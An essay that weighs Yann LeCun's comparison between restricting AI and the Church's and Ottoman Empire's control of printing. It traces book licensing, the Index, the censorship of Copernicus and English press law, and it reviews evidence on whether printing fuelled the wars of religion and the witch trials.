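# The Church's fear of printing as an argument against restricting AI

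## The argument that restricting AI repeats the Church's mistake

Johannes Gutenberg began printing books with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Presses spread across Europe over the following decades, and the Catholic Church made printers seek permission before publishing. From 1559 it also issued the Index of Prohibited Books, which listed books Catholics were forbidden to print or read. In the Ottoman Empire, the first press under Muslim management opened only in the 1720s. Some opponents of restricting artificial intelligence argue from this history that anyone who holds AI back out of fear repeats the mistake of the Church and the sultans. People who worry about AI reply that more than a century of religious war followed the spread of printing.

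The best-known advocate of the comparison is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up developing systems meant to predict the results of their actions in the physical world. He thinks that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's AI assistants, will not lead to human-level intelligence. Forlini (2026) reports that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction. He has opposed pauses in research and limits on who may use the strongest models. Above all, he defends open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone can run or change the model and no one can recall it.

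### From a research pause to open weights

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk. In April Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, held an online conversation with LeCun about why they both thought the letter was a bad idea. LeCun's first reaction was that the letter smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", that is, of deliberately keeping people from knowledge.

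Later in the conversation, LeCun used printing as a warning against regulating a technology that people want. He said the Church had claimed that the press would destroy society, "and it did": people read the Bible for themselves, and the Protestant movement and religious wars followed. But printing also spread science and the ideas of the Enlightenment, and LeCun judged its overall effect good. By his account, the Ottoman Empire stopped the press to protect religious orthodoxy and political power, and a region that had been dominant in mathematics and science became "an intellectual backwater". He argued that AI amplifies human intelligence, so stopping it would be a similar step back.

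Ng's own objections to the pause were more practical. He thought competing companies and countries would not keep to it, and that laws to enforce it would be terrible innovation policy. He also thought restricting research could be sensible, depending on the danger, a point LeCun did not take up. Ng considered the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, a good idea because a new pathogen really could have escaped. He saw no realistic way for an AI to escape.

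By October 2023 LeCun was accusing Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying", in a post quoted by Futurism. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported his fear that this would lead to a small number of companies controlling AI.

LeCun gave the fullest version of the printing story in March 2024, at the end of a long interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that cheap books gave many more people a reason to learn to read. Without them, he argued, there would have been no Enlightenment and no American or French Revolution, and Europeans might still live under feudal regimes. The Church disliked printing, he said, "but they had no choice". He again counted the wars of religion among printing's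 harms. He said they lasted 200 years, though these conflicts between Catholics and Protestants ran from the 1520s to 1648.

LeCun also refined his account of the Ottoman ban on printing. He now said that it had covered only Arabic, and that printers in the empire could produce books in Latin or Hebrew. He had assumed that the rulers wanted to keep control of the population and its religion, but Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI in the United Arab Emirates, had told him of another motive, to protect a powerful guild of calligraphers. LeCun then asked whom a ban on AI would protect. His answer in 2024 was workers afraid for their jobs, and he relayed economists' view that mass unemployment would not come. Earlier in the interview, he had said that people who want AI "under lock and key" for security reasons could bring about a future in which a few companies control everyone's information.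 This became his main worry in later statements.

In June 2026 the United States government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. That month, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, LeCun compared the move to a ban on the printing press. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) gives his position as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", though the report is credited to the Dutch outlet Emerce and the English wording may be a translation. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the same fair he told the journalist Steven Levy that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", and that whoever blocks language models as dangerous is "a medieval obscurantist". LeCun was therefore defending public access to Anthropic's models and attacking Anthropic at the same event. Alcolea (2026),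 in *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*, took the obscurantism remark as a message to companies that call their own models too dangerous to release.

LeCun was more careful at the United Nations' Open Source Week, also in June. According to the transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that limiting access to AI for security reasons is "to some extent" like limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century, and mentioned that some of his friends disagree. He also promoted an alternative, Project Tapestry, in which institutions in many countries would train one open model together, each keeping its own data and exchanging only parameters. Any government or company could then adapt the model.

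Yann LeCun made the sharpest statement of this argument so far in a post on X on 22 November 2026. He was replying to a video of Dario Amodei telling a Senate committee in July 2023 that a developer who releases a model in an uncontrolled way can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. LeCun accused Amodei of always "hyping the dangers" in order to get open models outlawed and keep control for himself. The Ottomans, he wrote, had banned Arabic printing for a similar reason, to "keep in control of the dogma". The quotations are from *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). Amodei had already said in July that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

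LeCun's targets had changed considerably by then. The pause proposed in the letter would have stopped developers from creating stronger models for half a year. The American order kept some would-be users from accessing existing models, and a ban on open weights would stop developers from publishing models they had already made. These later targets are much closer to what the Church did with books. LeCun still opposes slowing research, though. In Seoul in October 2026, he rejected calls from Amodei and Altman for slower development, citing the limits of current AI, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

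### The premises

LeCun has made the argument in talks and posts, a piece at a time. Put together in its strongest form, it runs roughly like this:

1. Large language models spread knowledge to people who lacked it, as the printing press did.
2. Those who restrict such a technology are protecting their own control, whatever danger they name.
3. The gains from spreading knowledge by print outweighed the harms, even counting the wars of religion.
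4. Societies that restricted printing fell behind those that did not.

So restricting language models would cost a society more than it saved, and people who call for it deserve suspicion.

The argument depends mostly on the likeness between a language model and a printing press, since without it the rest of the argument applies only to books. LeCun bases the likeness on his low opinion of what language models do. He told the UN audience that they are good at storing declarative knowledge and regurgitating it at the right moment, and that they are "not very smart". He made exceptions for coding and mathematics, where he said models can invent things because a computer can check the result automatically, and he repeated these exceptions in Seoul.

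They are awkward exceptions for the argument, because a model that writes a new working program is not copying existing text as a press does. Coding also raises one of the disputed dangers. Alcolea recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model because, in the wrong hands, it could find vulnerabilities and break into systems. LeCun thinks that the dangers are greatly overstated and that defenders will have AI at least as good as the attackers', but this reply does not depend on the comparison with printing.

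The charge about control concerns motives. If true, it is a reason to check the alleged dangers more carefully, but they could still be real. LeCun can point to a precedent for exaggeration. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then vice-president of research, released only a reduced version of its model GPT-2 for fear that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) describes a later test by Cornell researchers, who had the model's output rated for credibility on a ten-point scale. A mid-sized version scored 6.72 and the full version 6.91. This result is evidence against only one warning about one early model. The alleged motive also fits a company that sells closed models, which gains if open ones become illegal, better than it fits Bengio and Russell, who signed the pause letter but were university professors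 with no such product to protect. LeCun granted in 2023 that some of the signatories had reasonable worries. He also has a stake of his own, as the head of a company committed to open source.

Like LeCun, the economist Tyler Cowen thinks the gains from printing outweighed the harms. He argued this in March 2023, shortly before the conversation with Ng, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution that does not mention the Church. Cowen writes that the press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and perhaps the wars of religion. He still thinks anyone replaying world history "would take the printing press in a heartbeat".

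Cowen applies the history of printing to AI differently than LeCun does. Nobody in the early days of printing had any real idea what it would change, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He therefore recommends responding to detailed predictions of catastrophe with "radical agnosticism" rather than trying to refute them on their own terms. He anticipates the objection that no one would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land, and replies that staying on the ground is no longer possible. In his view, the calm decades that Americans are used to are ending anyway, other countries won't cooperate on a halt, and a delay might hand the lead to China. He still supports work on AI safety and has funded some of it.

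It is easy to agree with Cowen that we should choose the printing press "in a heartbeat" when we know how the next five and a half centuries went, but his own point is that people in 1450 did not. His agnosticism is also hard to reconcile with his expectation, in the same post, that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. His conclusion rests on the claim that standing still is impossible, and someone could accept that and still want to go more slowly.

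### A Church that failed and an empire that succeeded

The two historical cases support different conclusions. In LeCun's account, the Church could not stop printing, and Bibles and pamphlets spread anyway, followed by the Enlightenment. If AI is like printing in Europe, restricting it is futile. Restriction wastes effort and annoys people, but there is no reason to think from this case that it ruins anyone, since Europe got its Enlightenment regardless. The Ottomans, he says, did keep Arabic printing out for two centuries and lost their place in science as a result. If AI follows that case instead, restriction works and harms the society that imposes it.

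A defender could combine the cases to argue that a restriction on AI is either pointless because it fails or ruinous because it succeeds. This argument is stronger than either case alone, and LeCun has made both claims. He told his VivaTech audience that the American block would not have much effect in the end, according to TechCentral.ie, but at the UN he called limits on access very dangerous for a technology that gives a wide population all of human knowledge. The argument leaves out the many possibilities between total failure and a 200-year ban. The pause letter called for six months, and two centuries without Arabic presses are poor evidence about the effects of such a short pause, even if everything LeCun says about them is right.

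LeCun does not always distinguish the two cases either. In French Tech Journal's account of his VivaTech talk, the Church and the Ottoman Empire both tried to resist the press, but it brought mass literacy anyway. This makes the Ottoman ban a failure too, yet his November post about Amodei again treated it as effective. Historians still debate why the Ottomans were slow to adopt printing. Kuru (2026), in *The Ottoman Printing Press Debate*, blames an alliance of religious scholars and the state, disputing the revisionist view that the Ottomans did not need print.

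### Products and research

LeCun does not oppose all regulation. He told Ng that he was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people", and gave drugs, cars and aeroplanes as examples of products that governments rightly check. He opposed regulating research and development because he thought it would reduce the knowledge people need to make the technology safer. When someone in the audience asked what would justify a pause, he said that a company tries its product out on a small scale and, if it causes real rather than imagined harm, takes it off the market for engineers to correct. The first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and became safer step by step. A year later he told Fridman that jet engines had likewise taken decades of refinement to become reliable, and accepted that AI systems need some guardrails, just as free speech has some limits.

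The line between products and research is hard to draw, and LeCun had trouble with it in the same conversation. He said OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development and no longer research. But the pause letter was about training models stronger than GPT-4, so by his description much of what it would have halted was product development. He did not say whether halting that could be justified, only that government should step in where a product endangers public safety.

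The distinction helps him even less in the disputes of 2026. The Anthropic models that the United States withheld from foreigners were commercial products, and an open-weight model reaches the public as soon as people download it. By LeCun's rule, governments may regulate both if they do real harm, so his case against the restrictions must rest on his judgement that the harm is small, which people can dispute without being obscurantists. His procedure also assumes that someone can recall a faulty product. Nobody can recall published weights, as Amodei argued in the testimony that LeCun was answering in November.

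## How the Church and the English crown controlled printed books

The clergy were among the first customers of the press, although LeCun told Fridman that the Church disliked printing but had no choice. In 1454 and 1455, while Gutenberg was producing his Bible, Mainz printers were already printing indulgences, certificates by which the Church remitted punishment for sins. They left blanks for the buyer's name and the date. By 1489 the papacy had been using the press for more than three decades, according to Bridwell Library's *Fifteenth-Century Papal Bull Granting Indulgences and Privileges*.

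Bishops also wanted uniform service books, because handwritten copies of the prayers and the Mass differed from church to church. In 1457 Cardinal Nicholas of Cusa forbade any change to the Mass books of his diocese, on pain of excommunication, and a Vatican librarian later credited him with arranging to bring "this holy art" of printing to Rome. According to Kawohl's *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*, Bishop Rudolf of Scherenberg first commissioned a printed guide so that his priests could correct their own manuscripts, but 250 copies were still in stock six years later. In 1479 he brought in three printers from Strasbourg to produce a new breviary, the book of daily prayers. People were not yet used to the copies of an edition being identical. At Regensburg in 1485, proofreaders checked every copy of a new Mass book separately and thanked God for the "divine miracle"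 that they all matched.

### Licensing before Luther

Rudolf also ordered the printing of one of the earliest censorship edicts, which Berthold of Henneberg, the Archbishop of Mainz, had issued on 22 March 1485. Berthold called printing a divine art and was proud that it came from his city. But he forbade anyone to print or sell German translations of Greek, Latin or other works until scholars at Mainz or Erfurt had approved them. He argued that German was too poor a language for theology, and that uneducated men and women could not pick out the true meaning of Scripture for themselves. He did not name specific books. Kawohl compares his position to that of a publisher claiming exclusive rights in the Bible.

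This was pre-publication licensing, a rule that nothing may be printed until an authority has read and approved it. Pope Sixtus IV gave the University of Cologne powers of censorship in 1479, and Innocent VIII tried to extend licensing to the whole Church in a bull of 17 November 1487. Six days earlier he had issued a bull on indulgences, which Gutenberg's former associate Peter Schoeffer printed in Mainz (Incunabula Short Title Catalogue, *Bulla 11 Nov. 1487 "Ut indulgentiae et facultates"*). Most bishops ignored the censorship bull, and according to Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* (2019), a history sympathetic to the censors, only the Archbishop of Cologne published it. Alexander VI reissued the censorship bull in 1501 for four German church provinces.

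The Fifth Lateran Council accepted a general rule on printing from Leo X on 4 May 1515. In its text, *On printing books*, he wrote that printing had been perfected "with God's assistance" and had brought many benefits, since people could now own many books at small expense. But he complained that some printers were selling books with errors against the faith and attacks on prominent people. The rule forbade anyone to print anything without signed approval from both the local inquisitor and the bishop or his delegate. In Rome, the examiners were the pope's vicar and the Master of the Sacred Palace, the pope's own theologian. Examiners had to give approval free of charge and without delay, on pain of excommunication.

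A printer who disobeyed faced excommunication, a fine of 100 ducats towards the building of St Peter's, and a year's suspension from printing, and the authorities would burn the books. The printer would keep the press and could go back to work after the year. Leo had the decree itself printed. According to The Morgan Library's *Bulla super impressione librorum*, the first edition had a mistake on its first page, which someone corrected with a pasted slip.

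When Leo praised printing, popes and bishops had been paying printers for sixty years. This makes it hard to dismiss his praise as politeness before a restriction, or to argue that they disliked printing itself. They feared particular books and particular readers. The Church sought to control content and did not ban the press, so LeCun's claim that it expected the press to destroy society needs correcting.

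As evidence that the Church feared printing, people sometimes quote the vicar of Croydon, who supposedly preached under Henry VIII that the clergy must "root out printing" or printing would root them out. The line is usually quoted without citing a record of the sermon. Writers who do give a source tend to cite the Protestant historian John Foxe, who devoted a chapter of his *Book of Martyrs* to the benefit of printing and was not a neutral witness to what Catholic priests said about it. Even if the quotation is genuine, it is the opinion of one English vicar, and no pope adopted it as policy.

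### The Index

Luther published his theses against indulgences in 1517, two years after Leo's decree. In June 1520 Leo banned all of Luther's writings, including future ones. Rome did not publish a general list of forbidden books until 1559, after several other authorities had issued their own. The University of Notre Dame's *Introduction to Inquisition Censorship documents* credits the University of Paris with the first formal index, in 1544, followed by Louvain in 1546, the Portuguese Inquisition in 1547 and Venice in 1549.

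The order of events matters for the comparison with AI. Licensing came first, when nobody knew what printing would do to the Church, and it failed to stop the Reformation. The Index came when much of northern Europe was already Protestant. The Church was trying to keep the remaining Catholics away from a movement whose effects it had seen, so the Index is a poor example of panic about a new invention.

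Paul IV's Index of 1559 condemned the complete works of nearly 550 writers, according to EBSCO's *Paul III Establishes the Index of Prohibited Books*. The ban covered their books on every subject, so it forbade Catholics to read the Protestant Conrad Gesner's encyclopedia of animals as well as Luther's theology. Paul also banned future books from any printer who had published heretics. *Index of Prohibited Books* (Hilgers, 1910) reports, from a document that scholars found only in 1909, that Paul's own officials softened the rules in June 1559.

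The Council of Trent, the assembly of bishops that reformed the Catholic Church, prepared a replacement, which Pius IV issued in 1564. It came with ten rules, which remained in force until 1897. Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *Council of Trent* gives them in English. The rules banned everything by the leaders of heresies, such as Luther and Calvin, but allowed lesser heretics' books on other subjects once theologians had approved them. Laypeople needed written permission to read the Bible in their own language. The rules forbade obscene books, except for elegantly written ancient ones, which teachers still had to keep from children. They also banned books of magic and fortune-telling, but allowed observations useful for navigation, farming and medicine.

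The tenth rule repeated Leo's licensing requirement and added a system of inspection. The author had to leave a signed copy with the examiner, so that nobody could change the text after approval. The approval, called the imprimatur (Latin for "let it be printed"), had to appear at the front of the book. Officials were to visit printing houses and bookshops often, and booksellers had to keep an approved list of their stock. Anyone bringing books into a city had to report them, and heirs had to show inherited books to the authorities before using them. Readers of heretical books were excommunicated immediately, without a trial.

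### How Rome judged a book and enforced the decision

Pius V created a committee of cardinals, the Congregation of the Index, in 1571 to keep the list up to date. It normally considered a book only after somebody denounced it to Rome, and some important works stayed off the list because nobody denounced them. Two readers examined each denounced book between the Congregation's meetings, which were held several times a year. The members then discussed the book and made a decision, which the pope had to approve.

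The Congregation could clear a book, prohibit it outright, or suspend it *donec corrigatur*, "until corrected". A Catholic author could defend the work or prepare an edition without the offending passages. Most suspensions had no clear end, because the Congregation rarely specified what owners should cross out in copies they already had. The astronomer and historian Owen Gingerich found that it announced specific corrections for only one book in its history. A Master of the Sacred Palace published a volume of corrections to various works in 1607, but it never became binding, according to Catholic Answers.

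Enforcement depended on local bishops and inquisitors and, outside the pope's own territories, on the ruler. French officials decided for themselves which books to ban and did not recognise the Roman Index. Spain had its own Inquisition and lists, and its inspectors visited printers, booksellers, private libraries and ships. But the Spanish index grew from 72 pages in 1559 to more than a thousand in 1632, and the University of Notre Dame doubts that inspectors regularly leafed through such a volume on their rounds. After the decree of 1515, one inquisitor might also condemn a book that another accepted, as the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *May 4* notes.

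Printers evaded the rules by leaving their name and city off the title page, until inspectors began to treat a missing name as suspicious. Some readers had licences to use forbidden books, but the pope revoked these in 1558. Protestants found the lists useful too. In 1601 a publisher in the French town of Saumur reprinted a Spanish list of required deletions, with an essay on how harmless many of the passages were. In 1627 Thomas James, former librarian of the Bodleian in Oxford, recommended such a list as a guide to books worth collecting.

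The Church kept the Index going for another three centuries. The last edition, in 1948, listed about 4,000 titles. In June 1966 the Vatican announced that the Index no longer had the force of church law.

### How many copies of Copernicus the censors reached

The Congregation published corrections for only one book, Copernicus's *De revolutionibus*, which argued that the Earth moves around the Sun. The instructions were so exact that historians can check who followed them. Gingerich spent decades examining nearly every surviving copy of the first two editions, printed at Nuremberg in 1543 and Basel in 1566.

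For seventy years the Church did not restrict Copernicus's *On the Revolutions*. Andreas Osiander, a Lutheran clergyman, had added an unsigned preface saying that the theory was a method for calculating the positions of the planets and need not be true. Conflict began when Kepler and Galileo insisted that the Earth really moved and that readers should interpret the Bible accordingly. On 5 March 1616 the Congregation of the Index declared the doctrine false and suspended the book until it was corrected.

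In *The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus*, Gingerich (1981) attributes an internal report on the censors' aims to Cardinal Bonifacio Caetani. Caetani argued that the Church had to preserve the book because it needed astronomy for its calendar, but that cutting out the Earth's motion would destroy the whole system. He therefore proposed changing only the passages where Copernicus presented that motion as fact. The decree of 1620 listed about a dozen corrections along these lines. For instance, a chapter "On the demonstration of the three-fold motion of the earth" became one on "the hypothesis" of that motion. The censors also deleted a sentence praising the Creator's handiwork, apparently because it made God seem to endorse the system.

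Gingerich found the corrections in 33 of about 400 copies in Europe, or one in twelve. He traced where the copies had been in 1620 and concluded that owners or officials had corrected about 60% of those in Italy and relatively few elsewhere. If nearly all 33 were in Italy at that time, Italy held only around 55 of the 400. He found few corrected copies in France, even though Jesuits owned many of the books there, and none in Spain or Portugal. Juan de Pineda, the theologian who edited the Spanish index, left Copernicus's own text unchanged in his copy.

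The count measures only obedience to the 1620 decree, and people also cut copies for other reasons. Pineda cut out a treatise by Copernicus's Protestant pupil Rheticus, which the Basel printer had included in the same volume. A copy at the University of Rochester lacks the same treatise, and somebody has pasted over Rheticus's name on the title page. Gingerich could also count only surviving copies. His later worldwide census reached 601, about half of those originally printed, according to the London Review of Books' *The Book Nobody Read*. Censors could have destroyed some of the rest, but the decree gave them little reason to, since corrections in pen were enough to make a copy legal.

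Even people who obeyed often did so half-heartedly. Galileo crossed out the passages in his own copy so lightly that they were still easy to read. Gingerich thinks the decree's main effect was probably free publicity. He considers Galileo's trial in 1633 far more harmful because it discouraged scientists across Catholic Europe. The Church was much better at frightening living authors than at correcting books already in libraries across the continent.

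### Kings and Protestants did the same

King Francis I of France came much closer than any pope to banning the printing press. His predecessor, Louis XII, had exempted printers from a tax in 1513 and called their invention "rather divine than human", according to Books On Books' *Bookmark — Anniversary of the Book's Freedom from Taxation*. Francis was a patron of scholars, but in October 1534 Protestants put up posters against the Mass in Paris and on the door of his bedchamber. More appeared on 13 January 1535, and Francis responded by banning all printing until further notice, as The Freelance History Writer's *The French Reformation and the Day of the Placards* recounts. He soon recalled the edict, which a nineteenth-century history of the French Protestants in the online library CCEL calls "rash and shameful". The French crown went back to controlling content, and from 1551 its officials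 had to unpack and inspect all books entering the country.

In England the crown took over censorship as it broke with Rome. In 1538 Henry VIII, by then head of the Church of England, ordered printers to get a royal licence for books in English. In 1557 his Catholic daughter Mary I chartered the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. With few exceptions, only its members could print, and the company could search for illegal presses. Mary's Protestant sister Elizabeth kept the arrangement, which gave the guild a monopoly and helped the government police the book trade.

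The Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, tightened the system in 1586. It limited printing to London and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, and had the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London license books. A second decree in 1637 was stricter. Parliament abolished the court in 1641, during the quarrel with Charles I that led to civil war. Controls then collapsed and pamphlets multiplied. Parliament brought licensing back in June 1643, with licensers it appointed itself.

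John Milton attacked this order in *Areopagitica*, which he published without a licence in November 1644. He argued that people reach the truth by reading bad arguments as well as good ones, and that few capable men would want the tedious job of licenser. He also told his fellow English Protestants that they were copying the Inquisition and the Council of Trent. He recalled visiting the aged Galileo, whom the Inquisition still held under arrest. LeCun's charge against the opponents of open models is therefore at least as old as 1644.

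Milton was less liberal than his reputation suggests. He would not tolerate Catholic writings, and he accepted that the authorities could destroy harmful books after publication. In 1651 he licensed a government newspaper for a time. Parliament ignored his pamphlet, but one official licenser, Gilbert Mabbott, came to share his objection. Mabbott gave up the post in May 1649 and offered reasons against licensing books at all, according to records quoted in a book on LitRes.

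### Why English licensing ended

After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 put the old controls into a statute. It was in force until 1679 and again from 1685. In early 1695 a committee of the House of Commons recommended renewing it, but the House refused. When the Lords put it back into the bill, the Commons sent them eighteen reasons for leaving it out, which British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* reproduces. The Lords gave way the next day, 18 April, and the Act expired in May.

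The first of the eighteen reasons is that the Act had failed at its purpose of preventing seditious books. Few of the others concern freedom of speech, and many are complaints about trade. The Stationers held a monopoly on most of the classical authors and sold bad editions at "extravagant" prices, while the Act kept better foreign ones out. No customs officer could open a package of books unless a Stationer and a learned man appointed by the bishops were present, so imported books could sit in the customs house until they rotted. The Commons also objected that an officer could not know a package contained books until he had opened it.

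Some of the objections went beyond commerce. The Act let officials search anyone's house by day or night on suspicion of unlicensed books. It also banned "offensive" books without defining the word, and the Commons worried about what it would have meant if the Catholic James II had kept his throne.

The philosopher John Locke supplied many of these arguments through his friend Edward Clarke, the member of parliament who presented the list. Locke believed that people should be free to print whatever they may lawfully say, but *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* (Deazley, 2008) shows that he directed most of his anger at the Stationers, the "dull wretches" who overcharged scholars. Clarke's own bill would even have kept licensing for books on religion, law, history and affairs of state. It failed mainly because it did not protect the booksellers' property in their titles.

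Members of Parliament kept trying to regulate the press. Over the next ten years they made twelve more attempts to do so by statute, but only one succeeded, a law against blasphemy. Locke had wanted every book to carry the name of its printer or bookseller, who would answer in court for anything illegal in it. English printers no longer needed permission in advance, but the government could still prosecute them for what they published. Deazley recounts that in May 1695 the Lords Justices declared that seditious libel was still a crime at common law, and printers could go to prison for it.

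## What printing cost, and what suppressing it cost

In 1485 Archbishop Berthold of Mainz feared that uneducated readers would misunderstand Scripture. Forty years later, German peasants rose against their lords with a printed list of demands, the Twelve Articles, which cited the Bible and promised to drop any demand that Scripture contradicted. The lords' armies killed perhaps 100,000 people. France's religious wars began in 1562, and the Thirty Years' War in 1618.

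The best reply to LeCun rests on this history. Churchmen who feared that uncontrolled printing would break up their society were right, whatever their motives, and generations of Europeans suffered as a result. Someone born in Germany in 1600 lived through the Thirty Years' War and died long before the Enlightenment. Printing could be good over five centuries and still be a disaster for many of the people who saw it spread, and people living through the arrival of AI are in the same position as those people.

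### Who makes this reply, and LeCun's answer

Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, comes close to this argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He attributes the English Civil War largely to the growth of printing, which helped religious dissenters find one another and made people more aware of neighbours who disagreed with them. In a passage that NAB Amplify quotes, he expects widely available AI to be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press". He thinks the danger comes from technology changing faster than institutions can adapt.

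Hammond dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but they collapsed in 1641, before the fighting started in 1642. The correction helps his case. He also says he is not arguing for a pause. He wants faster work on defensive uses of AI, and he worries that open release could spread dangerous capabilities before defences are ready.

Two prominent replies to Cowen's 2023 post do not use the wars, which Cowen himself had mentioned. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, attacks the step from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine". He writes that one could point to a hundred major inventions that failed to kill humanity, but also to about a dozen times when more intelligent human species replaced their predecessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, agrees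 that printing was good and adds that it arrived gradually. But he argues that AI is a new intelligence that will exceed our own, so he doesn't expect the record of earlier tools to hold for it.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses early printing as a warning in his book *Nexus*, but his main example is witch-hunting. As Wink (2025) summarises it in *Information has no essential link to truth*, *The Hammer of Witches*, a witch-hunter's manual from the 1480s, far outsold Copernicus. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari argues that finding truth takes more work than producing fiction, so more information helps only where institutions such as universities and courts separate the two. He also says that people decide what a press prints, while an AI can make decisions itself. If he is right, the history of printing may understate the danger from AI, but it is also weaker evidence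 about that danger.

LeCun himself raised the religious wars, telling Fridman he doubted that anyone today would call printing's overall effect negative, even counting those wars (CEO Interviews, *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press*, 2024). In the conversation with Ng, he said that society should maximise the good effects of a new technology and minimise the bad ones, which need not mean stopping it. He saw "no intrinsic qualitative difference" between AI and earlier advances, a claim that Mowshowitz and Harari deny.

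Hardly anyone thinks the Church should have destroyed the presses, though this is a good answer to those who do. It is less satisfying to someone who would have liked the same books with fewer massacres. "Anyone today" also leaves out the people who suffered at the time. A commenter on Transformer, an AI newsletter, argues that we accept old inventions because we were born after them, and that humanity never collectively decided they were a good idea.

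LeCun could reply that better remedies than censorship existed. The Edict of Nantes, which ended the civil war in France in 1598 and gave Protestants legal rights, did not depend on getting rid of printing. But France reached that settlement only after more than thirty years of fighting, which illustrates Hammond's point about slow institutions.

### Did printing cause the wars of religion?

The reply to LeCun depends on two claims, that printing spread Protestantism and that Protestantism led to war. Economists have tested the first. They can't simply compare cities with and without presses, because a rich, literate city was more likely to attract a printer and might have turned Protestant even without one.

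Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, avoids this problem by using each city's distance from Mainz, where printing began. Early printers spread from there, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press for reasons that had little to do with their religious leanings. He estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A draft of the same paper, Rubin (2012), put it at 52.1 points. Fourie explains in *What is an Incunabulum?* that the method also requires distance from Mainz to have had no connection with the spread of the Reformation except through printing. That is difficult to guarantee, because cities near Mainz were in the Holy Roman Empire, where many princes and city councils could choose their own religion, while towns under the French or Spanish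 crown had much less freedom to do so.

Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini's *A time to print, a time to reform* found that towns with mechanical clocks were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, and that presses helped Protestantism spread. Rubin worked on this study too, so it is not a fully independent check. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015) summarises research on more than 190 cities and towns, 55 of which had printing before 1517. Cities with more competing printing firms later produced more Protestant works, even after the researchers allowed for how much the cities had printed before. A bishop could presumably control a single printer more easily than several rivals.

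The spread of the Reformation depended on rulers as well as readers. In *Adopting a new religion*, Cantoni studied when German territories introduced the Reformation and how far they were from Wittenberg, where Luther taught. He argues that the relationship between the two reflects political caution. For much of the sixteenth century, nobody knew whether the emperor would tolerate Protestants, so a local lord took less of a risk in converting if a strong neighbour had already done so.

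It is harder to test whether Protestantism led to war. The Thirty Years' War was the worst of these conflicts. In *Europe's Tragedy* (2009), the historian Peter Wilson estimates that the Holy Roman Empire lost 15 to 20 per cent of its population, with disease killing many more people than battle. The pre-war population was more than 20 million, so at least three million people were lost. Even 15 per cent is a larger share than the Soviet Union lost in the Second World War.

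Wilson does not consider the Thirty Years' War primarily a religious war. It began when Protestant nobles in Bohemia revolted against their Habsburg king over political as well as religious rights, and it grew into a struggle over the emperor's authority and the balance of power between states. Catholic France paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the Catholic emperor, then joined the war itself in 1635. Attributing all of the war's deaths to printing would therefore be a mistake.

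Europeans also fought over religion before they had printing presses. After the Council of Constance burned the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus in 1415, his followers defeated several crusades sent against them, decades before Gutenberg. But Hus's movement stayed largely within Bohemia and its neighbours, while Luther's spread across northern Europe in a generation. Printing probably did much to help Luther's movement spread further.

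New Savanna's *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023) objects to this way of arguing. It argues that printing spread ideas but did not create them, and gives more credit for modern science to calculation with Arabic numerals, which reached Europe in the Middle Ages. The objection is aimed at Cowen and others who credit printing with intellectual progress, but it applies equally to people who blame printing for the wars. Anyone who holds Luther's ideas against the press should also credit it for Galileo's.

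Suppression caused some of the violence. In 1550 the emperor Charles V made printing or owning heretical books in the Netherlands punishable by death. Opposition to these heresy laws helped start the Dutch revolt in the 1560s, which led to eighty years of war. Anyone who blames printing for the deaths in that war has to explain why censorship isn't to blame.

### Witch-hunting manuals

The evidence connecting printing with witch trials is more direct, because historians can date both the books and the trials. *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (2024), by Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao, compared the timing of trials in 553 cities between 1400 and 1679 with the publication of manuals such as *The Hammer of Witches*. It found that new editions made later trials more likely. Once one city began holding trials, others nearby also tended to do so.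 Across Europe, courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them.

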